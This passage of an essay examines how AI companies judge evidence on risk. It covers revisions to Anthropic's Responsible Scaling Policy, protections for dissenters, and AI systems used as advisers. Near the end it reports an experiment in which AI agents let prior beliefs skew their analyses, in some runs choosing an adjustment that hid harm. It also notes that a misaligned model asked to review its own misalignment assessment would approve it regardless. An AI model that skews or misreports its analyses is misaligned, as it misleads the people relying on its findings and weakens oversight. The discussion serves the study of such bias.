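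Unlike a clinical trial, a company's policy has no set end, so the company can rewrite its threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had several versions. The first, in September 2023, required stricter protections for models with more dangerous abilities and committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its protections fell behind. In October 2024, citing a year's experience, Anthropic replaced it with a version it described as more flexible. The new version retained the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

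The revision of May 2025 was small but awkwardly timed. About a week before Anthropic first applied its third level of protection to a model, it narrowed that level's requirement to defend against model theft, so that the requirement no longer covered some employees who already had access to the relevant systems. Critics saw the company weakening a standard just before it had to meet it. It may also have been sensible to drop a requirement that added little real security. In the same month, though, Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, because it could not rule that out.

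Version 3, in February 2026, made the largest change. Anthropic no longer promised to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular risk reports. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often had not shown clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped.

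This is the "someone less careful will build it" argument, and it may be correct. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it could have made the same argument, and it made the promise anyway. By 2026 the evidence about rivals and governments had changed, but the company also had more to lose by keeping the promise, which is the situation an advance commitment is meant for.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* found both improvements and retreats in the new policy. Security now had to protect against insiders, which reversed part of the May 2025 change. Risk reports were to be candid even about models that were dangerous in themselves but added little to the danger from rivals' models. But Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review of those reports.

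A company can use the distinction between total and added danger to justify selling a dangerous model. If three companies each sell a model that can help someone make the same weapon, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, even though withdrawing all three would remove the danger. A threshold for added danger might therefore never stop any of them. If companies report the total danger candidly, a government can at least see that it needs to act on all three.

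By August, Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and had changed its rules for reviewing the risk reports. First definitions of such thresholds are bound to need correction. But the company revised the research threshold in the same half-year in which its models came close to it, and outsiders can have trouble telling a better definition from a more convenient one. Mowshowitz (2026) does not attribute the pattern to simple bad faith. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but still calls that culture inadequate.

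A fixed threshold therefore makes rationalisation more visible, though it doesn't prevent it. Instead of a team quietly deciding that a worrying result is acceptable, the company has to change a published document, and critics can compare the versions. This would be more useful if revisions that loosen a threshold took effect only after the next model, so that nobody writes a rule for a system already waiting for release. The company could also decide beforehand whether to act when the evidence is uncertain. For example, "we will act unless we can show that the speed-up is below two" would have settled the matter in August, whereas "we will act when the speed-up exceeds two" invites an argument about 1.97.

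### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

In Bénabou's model, a group in denial will want to silence whoever brings bad news, which is a reason to protect dissenters before there is any. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the companies not to punish people who raised concerns about risk, and to let them report anonymously to boards and regulators. In 2025, California passed a law that forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

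The law can protect an employee's job, but not their friendships or the value of their shares. The employees who told Mills in November 2026 that their companies' strongest models were unsafe still asked to remain anonymous. The protection also applies only to warnings of danger. A researcher at a campaign group who comes to think that the danger is small has no public authority to tell and depends on the group's willingness to listen.

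Organisations can also appoint a critic, but people discount someone who is only playing a part. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups that contained an assigned devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led others to come up with more and better ideas. The devil's advocate, even when making similar arguments, tended to make people think of further support for what they already believed.

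The next year, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues found something similar when they put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to make a business decision. Groups in which everyone started with the same preference mostly asked for information that supported it. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. This seemed to be partly because people who had met real disagreement were less confident and so more willing to read the other side.

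These were short exercises among people who would not have to work together afterwards, but they suggest that a company should give the critic's job to someone who already has doubts. Anthropic's pilot report came with a review by two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Hubinger has since warned publicly about the danger, so he hardly needs to pretend to have doubts. But he is still reviewing his own employer, and a company that chose only dissenters it found agreeable would lose much of the benefit. A campaign group could likewise ask whether anyone who reviews its reports thinks the danger is exaggerated.

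### AI advisers

Organisations have started to use AI systems to judge evidence on AI risk, partly because these systems have no salary or friends at the company that could bias their judgement. Barrett and colleagues propose that language models replace a panel of experts in estimating the probabilities in a safety case, which would let others repeat the exercise exactly. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used AI to help opposing scientists work on a dispute in psychology. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment in its models.

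Readers learn little from that last use when Claude's verdict is favourable. A well-behaved model would approve a sound assessment, but a misaligned one would also have reasons to approve it, so approval is likely either way and its Bayes factor is close to 1. Criticism from Claude would be more informative.

An AI model's prior beliefs can affect its analysis even when it has nothing to gain from the result. Yang gave four AI agents election returns and military forecasts, as well as the medical records described earlier, in a main experiment of 1,800 runs. The agents found more manipulation in election returns labelled "Venezuela" than in the same returns labelled "United States". They also judged an invasion more likely to succeed when identical data described Turkey attacking Cyprus rather than China attacking Taiwan. In most cases, they had said beforehand that they considered those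 answers more likely.

The agents also did more work when a result was unexpected. In records where the exposure was harmful, Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 4.5 further commands after fitting the correct model if the exposure was a vaccine, but only about 1.1 if it was alcohol. It then chose the mistaken adjustment, which hid part of the harm, in 66 per cent of the vaccine runs and 6 per cent of the alcohol runs. In records where the exposure was harmless, the difference in effort disappeared and it never chose that adjustment. Taber and Lodge's students likewise spent their extra time on arguments they disliked.

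Yang points out that using prior knowledge isn't always a fault, since vaccines are an unlikely cause of throat cancer. But whoever commissions the analysis may not know which beliefs went into it. A company that asked four models for an opinion might also mistake their agreement for four independent confirmations, though all four of Yang's agents shared the same view of alcohol and vaccines before they saw any data. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most consistent of the four, often applied a fixed rule of analysis regardless of the intermediate result, which amounts to an advance commitment.

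An AI adviser needs good judgement as well as freedom from bias. A model could be very good at solving problems with checkable answers and still be bad at judging which safety proposals are worth pursuing. A company could compare the model's choices with those of experts, but close agreement wouldn't prove the model unbiased, because the experts may have the same bias.

AI advisers therefore remove one source of bias but add another, and the employee who consults them still chooses the question, the model and which answer to pass on. As an inexpensive precaution based on Yang's method, a company could have an agent analyse the same safety data twice, labelled once as results from its own system and once as results from a rival's, and investigate any difference between the conclusions. It could do the same with human reviewers if they hadn't already guessed whose system it was.
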